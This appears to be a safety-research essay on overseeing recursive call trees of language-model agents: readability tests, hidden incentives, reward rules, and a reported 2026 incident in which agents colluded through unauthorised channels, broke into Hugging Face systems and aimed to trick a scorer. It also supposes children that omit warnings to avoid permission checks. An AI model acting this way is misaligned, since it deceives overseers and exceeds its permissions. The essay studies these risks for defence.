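Researchers could measure readability by replacing the receiver. They would record a message from a trained tree, give it to a person or an untrained model with the same context and tools, and see whether the newcomer can do the subtask. For comparison, both the newcomer and the trained child would also attempt the subtask without a message and with a plain request written by a person. The results might look like these invented ones:

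| Who does the subtask | No message | The root's message | A person's plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained child | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Untrained model | 5% | 35% | 70% |

The untrained model is less able than the child even with a plain request, so its lower score doesn't by itself show that the root's message is unreadable. The stronger evidence is that its score drops 35 points when the root's message replaces the plain request. If it scored 68 per cent with the root's message, the wording would be almost as clear as a person's.

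Another useful control is to substitute a message from a different task. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with agents that exchange numerical vectors. In one test, the right message raised accuracy from 8.6 to 72.9 per cent, while a message from another example left it at 9.3 per cent. When the researchers changed what the sender knew, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of cases.

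The same kind of change can expose words that have shifted in meaning. If researchers change "midnight to 3 a.m." to "3 to 6 a.m." in a request, the child should examine the later part of the log if the times still have their usual meaning. The researchers should also compare the newcomer's result with the child's, because the newcomer might complete a sensible task that isn't the one the child understood.

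A person could check for extra content by restating the root's message in their own words and giving that version to the trained child. If success drops, the original wording may have carried something a reader would miss, or the person may only have left out a detail. Restating messages from before outcome training would show how much success normally drops from restating alone. Replies need a similar test, in which a newcomer sees only what the child returned and decides what the parent should do next.

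A person takes about 25 minutes to read a chunk of 32,000 characters, so testing people on 100 subtasks under three conditions would require some 125 hours. Untrained models could replace people in most of these tests but not all, since the models in *GlossoGen* learned codes that people couldn't understand.

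## Whether the trained tree behaves as one outcome-seeking agent

Even if a person can read every message in a call tree, the calls might work together towards a high score in ways that no message mentions. An overseer who checked them one at a time would then be looking at pieces of a single agent. Training can produce such an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Reach: training rewards a node for effects outside its own task.
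- Coordination: nodes can act together, through messages or because they share parameters.
- Result: the reward depends on the state of the world, whatever anyone thinks of the steps that led there.

### A child that helps by disobeying

Suppose the root prompts a child to list every unusual event in the payment log between 3 and 6 a.m. The log for those hours contains hundreds of database errors, and this root tends to treat whatever it sees most often as the cause. It identifies the right line in 50 per cent of runs when it gets the full list, and in 80 per cent when the child leaves out the database errors.

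If every node receives the root's reward, a full list earns the child 0.5 on average and a trimmed list earns 0.8, so training teaches it to trim. The child can learn this while seeing only its own task, because the reward favours trimming. If each node is rewarded separately, a full list earns 1 and a trimmed list earns 0, provided the judge notices the omission. If the judge misses it, both lists earn 1, so trimming brings neither a penalty nor an advantage.

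Trimming happens to help the engineer here, but the same reward could train a child to omit a warning that would make the root stop and ask for permission.

Separate scores don't always remove reach. RAO restores some of it by falling back to the root's success and by giving a bonus for successful children, and SERA does so by rewarding delegation.

Coordination matters when one child can't help alone. Suppose two children both find the database errors, and the root goes wrong if either reports them. If each trims with probability p, the success rate is

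0.5 + 0.3p²

At p = 2 per cent, both children trim in only one run in 2,500, so a short experiment would probably miss the effect. The slope of the success rate is 0.6p, which starts small and grows as trimming spreads. Two separate models with a shared reward would each learn from a slope of only 0.3p. Shared parameters double the slope because an update that makes one child trim more does the same to the other, even if the children exchange no messages. Lyu and colleagues found a related effect in SERA, where learning to judge subtasks changed how the model solved them.

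An overseer who read the trimmed list before the root used it would mark it down because the root had asked for everything, but a developer who only reran the night to check the final answer would reward it. Rewarding results doesn't by itself make the nodes one agent, though. In TextCraft-Synth, for example, whether a child has made its item is a fact about the world, but it concerns only that child's own task.

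AsyncThink meets all three conditions because its organizer and workers share parameters and a reward based mainly on the final answer. Without the bonus and with a sound check on each subtask, RAO lacks reach below the root. Under PARL, the root is an outcome-trained agent and its frozen children are tools.

### Why imitation seemed to favour myopia

A node with reach is the opposite of a myopic one, which ignores later consequences. Imitation seemed likely to produce myopic models because M learns from recorded answers. Nothing M does during this training changes those answers or the next question, so planning ahead can't lower its loss.

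Iterated amplification complicates this because M helps produce its own future targets. Suppose M replied "I don't know" to every sub-question. The human would fall back on shorter, simpler answers, which M could imitate more easily in the next round. The training step doesn't reward M for making its targets easier, since it treats the human's answers as fixed. But a developer who trained ten versions of M and kept the one with the lowest loss might select a version that does this.

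A myopic model might also coordinate with its copies if it reasoned that they would choose as it does. One proposed remedy is to use a model that treats the choices of all other agents, including its copies, as fixed. Developers would still need a way to train such a model and confirm that they had succeeded.

### The credit that RAO leaves out

RAO has a similar gap between its training step and its objective J, the average reward across depths. Setting easier subtasks raises J, but without the bonus the training step doesn't push the model to set them.

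Let τ₀ be the root's run and τ₁ a child's run. The probability of the pair is π(τ₀) × π(τ₁), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient of the child's average reward has two terms:

Work term: E[R(τ₁) ∇ log π(τ₁)]

Request term: E[R(τ₁) ∇ log π(τ₀)]

The work term makes a child's successful work more likely. The request term makes a root's requests more likely when they lead to high-scoring children. The update that Gandhi and colleagues give multiplies each run's ∇ log π only by that run's own advantage, so it contains the work term but omits the request term. They present it as an estimate of the gradient of J without mentioning the omission. Their proof about the baseline shows only that subtracting b doesn't bias the update, not that the request term can be left out.

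Take again the root that succeeds half the time whatever it asks, with a child that completes 60 per cent of useful requests and every trivial one. If the root switches to trivial requests, the effects are:

| Bonus weight | Change in J | Part of the change that the update credits to the root |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| λ = 0.4 | +0.28 | +0.08 |

The bonus restores some of the missing credit, but only for immediate children. A grandchild's success affects the root's reward only if it helps the child or the root succeed.

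### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by making its readers more predictable. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. In these terms, J contains an incentive to set easy subtasks, and RAO's update hides it when λ is 0.

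In one of their tests, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1, so a myopic learner should defect. A basic policy-gradient method that counted only the immediate reward passed the test. RAO's update is also a policy-gradient update, which supports the view that omitting the request term removes any steady push towards easy subtasks.

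But the incentive reappeared when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained many learners at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though their individual updates still did not account for the future.

Developers run a loose version of this loop whenever they compare several training runs and keep the best. If they compare average reward over all nodes, they select for easy subtasks. Comparing the root's success instead avoids that problem but selects for anything that helps the root, including children that trim their lists. RAO's local rewards do not protect against this kind of selection.

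Even without an outer loop, ignoring later rewards wasn't always enough to stop the learner cooperating. In three runs out of five, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's value, went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves and appeared more valuable than they were. RAO keeps no such estimates, so this failure doesn't apply to it directly.

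Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner collects the benefit of each investment. It greatly reduced cooperation, though the rate still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and very frequent selection. It didn't work in a simulated news recommender. For call trees, a developer could give one candidate model's subtasks to another candidate's children, so that setting easy tasks would raise the other candidate's score.

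In that simulation, the outer loop increased the shift in readers only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Tests on a small model may therefore miss an incentive that a stronger one would respond to. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter and couldn't have represented a plan. A language model can reason about how its developers score it, so these results are only weak evidence about its aims. Even when an incentive is hidden, the behaviour can still arise for other reasons.

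### Four premises under five arrangements

The table applies the first four premises of the safety argument to five ways of training a tree. E marks a judgement based at least partly on experiments or documented training data, and R marks one based on reasoning from the training rule.

| Arrangement | P1: people would take or endorse each step | P2: the overseer is at least as able as the model | P3: no search that people didn't knowingly ask for | P4: acceptable steps make an acceptable whole |
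|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated traces | Not assured by model-written traces (E) | Yes, with an abler teacher (E) | Mostly (R) | Depends on the teacher's tree (R) |
| Root reward for every node | No (E) | For final results only (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Separate node rewards | Partly (E) | Yes with an exact check, doubtful with a fixed judge (E) | No, though each search is narrower (E) | Not assured (R) |
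| Trained root, frozen children | Not for the root (E) | For final results only (R) | Not for the root (E) | Not assured (R) |
| Step-by-step approval | Yes, if the ratings are sound (E) | Hard to meet (E) | Yes across steps (E), no within one (R) | Not assured (R) |

A model trained by imitation learns whatever its training traces contain. Zhang and colleagues taught recursion with traces in which they scripted the turns that hand work to a fresh copy of the model and used programs to supply the sub-calls' answers. A root reward reinforces steps only for appearing in successful runs. In Context-Folding, this produced overlong main threads, which its developers later penalised. RAO uses judges to enforce some human standards for how children work, but nobody rates the root's requests separately. PARL leaves the children unchanged, but its root had to be steered away from starting useless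 ones. Approval training directly rewards steps for being endorsed. MONA's experiments support this approach, but they did not test it in call trees.

Qwen3-Coder had 60 times as many parameters as the first recursive model trained to imitate it. A model that only copies its teacher's answers gains nothing from fooling the teacher. With a root reward or PARL, the scorer only has to recognise a correct final result. This is possible in the log case, but the steps are not judged. RAO's crafting game has an exact check for each subtask, but its judge for Oolong-Real was barely better at the main task than the agent it helped to train. Approval demands the most of the overseer, which has to foresee where a step will lead. Heath's learned overseer prevented hacking, but the agent rarely did what the designers wanted.

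Imitation searches only by selecting which traces to train on. Zhang and colleagues kept 2,277 calls whose answers passed a check, plus 202 that stopped correctly after two failed attempts. A reward for passing would have given those 202 calls no reward, so imitation can preserve a habit of stopping that outcome training might weaken. Training on the root's reward searches over everything that any node writes. Giving nodes separate rewards divides this into narrower searches, but RAO's agent still learned to launch unnecessary children when a bonus rewarded launching them. PARL confines the search to the root, which can still learn wordings that influence its children. Training on an overseer's approval removes the reward for plans spread over several steps, but a single step can still exploit the overseer's mistakes.

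A tree trained by imitation inherits whatever safety the teacher's tree had. Training the whole tree on the root's reward reinforces a harmful plan spread over many calls as much as a good plan with the same result. Rewarding each call separately discourages a child from helping the root in ways its request didn't ask for, but a child that does exactly what it was asked may still be serving a harmful plan. If the children are frozen, they can't learn to join such a plan, although the root could still assemble one from their individually harmless answers. If the reward is an overseer's approval, the overseer may approve a request without foreseeing how the child will carry it out.

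### What the trained model pursues

Whether training produces a model that really pursues the target (P5) depends on how the model generalises as well as on the training rule. If doing as asked always helps the root during training, a model that aims to complete its own task earns the same reward as one that aims at the root's success. Separate node rewards distinguish the two only in trees where these aims conflict. Such conflicts are probably rare in TextCraft-Synth, where children make ingredients that the root needs. Developers could create conflicts on purpose, as in the trimmed-list case, and check which aim the child pursues.

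Imitation has the same weakness, since a model with other aims could copy its teacher perfectly. Outcome training adds pressure because a shared reward strengthens reasoning about other nodes whenever that reasoning helps a run succeed.

An incident in July 2026 is indirect evidence that copies of a model can adopt one another's aims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents meant to be isolated during cybersecurity tests communicated through unauthorised channels, divided up work and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI believes the communication began as generalisation from multi-agent training. The group was not fully coherent, however, and some agents refused to take part.

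These agents were separate runs. No root had called them, and they had no common answer to produce. Many also expected the group's work to help them trick the tests' scorer, so their cooperation doesn't show that they valued the group's success for its own sake. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear whether any shared reward contributed. The incident makes coordination between copies more plausible, but it provides little evidence about how a given reward rule affects a call tree.

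### Whether a tree is easier to oversee

The realistic alternative to a tree is often a single agent that works on the same task for a long time. A tree may be easier to oversee than an equally capable single agent, even if both were trained with outcome rewards.

In the pure scheme of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, an overseer can see all the information a copy had about the run by reading only that copy's context. By contrast, a long-running agent might act at step 200 on something it read at step 10. A copy given 200 lines of log and one question also has few legitimate reasons to do anything unusual, such as open a network connection.

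Limits on the tree also help. Gandhi and colleagues allowed each node in the crafting game 25 steps during training, compared with 200 for the single agent, and capped the tree's depth. Because the calls happen in ordinary code, a developer can record each request, trace where its result goes, and block or rerun a call.

The same model solved far more hard crafting tasks as a tree than alone, so a tree may also be able to use a less capable model at each node. A single agent might need a larger model to match the tree's performance, and that model's individual steps would be harder to judge.

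On the other hand, a tree can give an overseer much more to read. On hard crafting tasks that both systems solved, the tree took 694 steps on average and the single agent took 252. The nodes also aren't fully isolated, since they share parameters, pass objects to one another and, in this game, draw on one inventory. An overseer who sees only one call can't easily tell whether a child trimmed its list to benefit the root or out of carelessness. A shared root reward makes this problem worse because it gives the trimming a purpose outside the call.

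Gandhi and colleagues measured success, speed and token use, none of which shows how easily a person could oversee the agents. To test that, researchers could take a tree and a single agent with equal success rates, plant the same sabotage in both, and count how often a monitor that can read only a fixed amount of text catches it.
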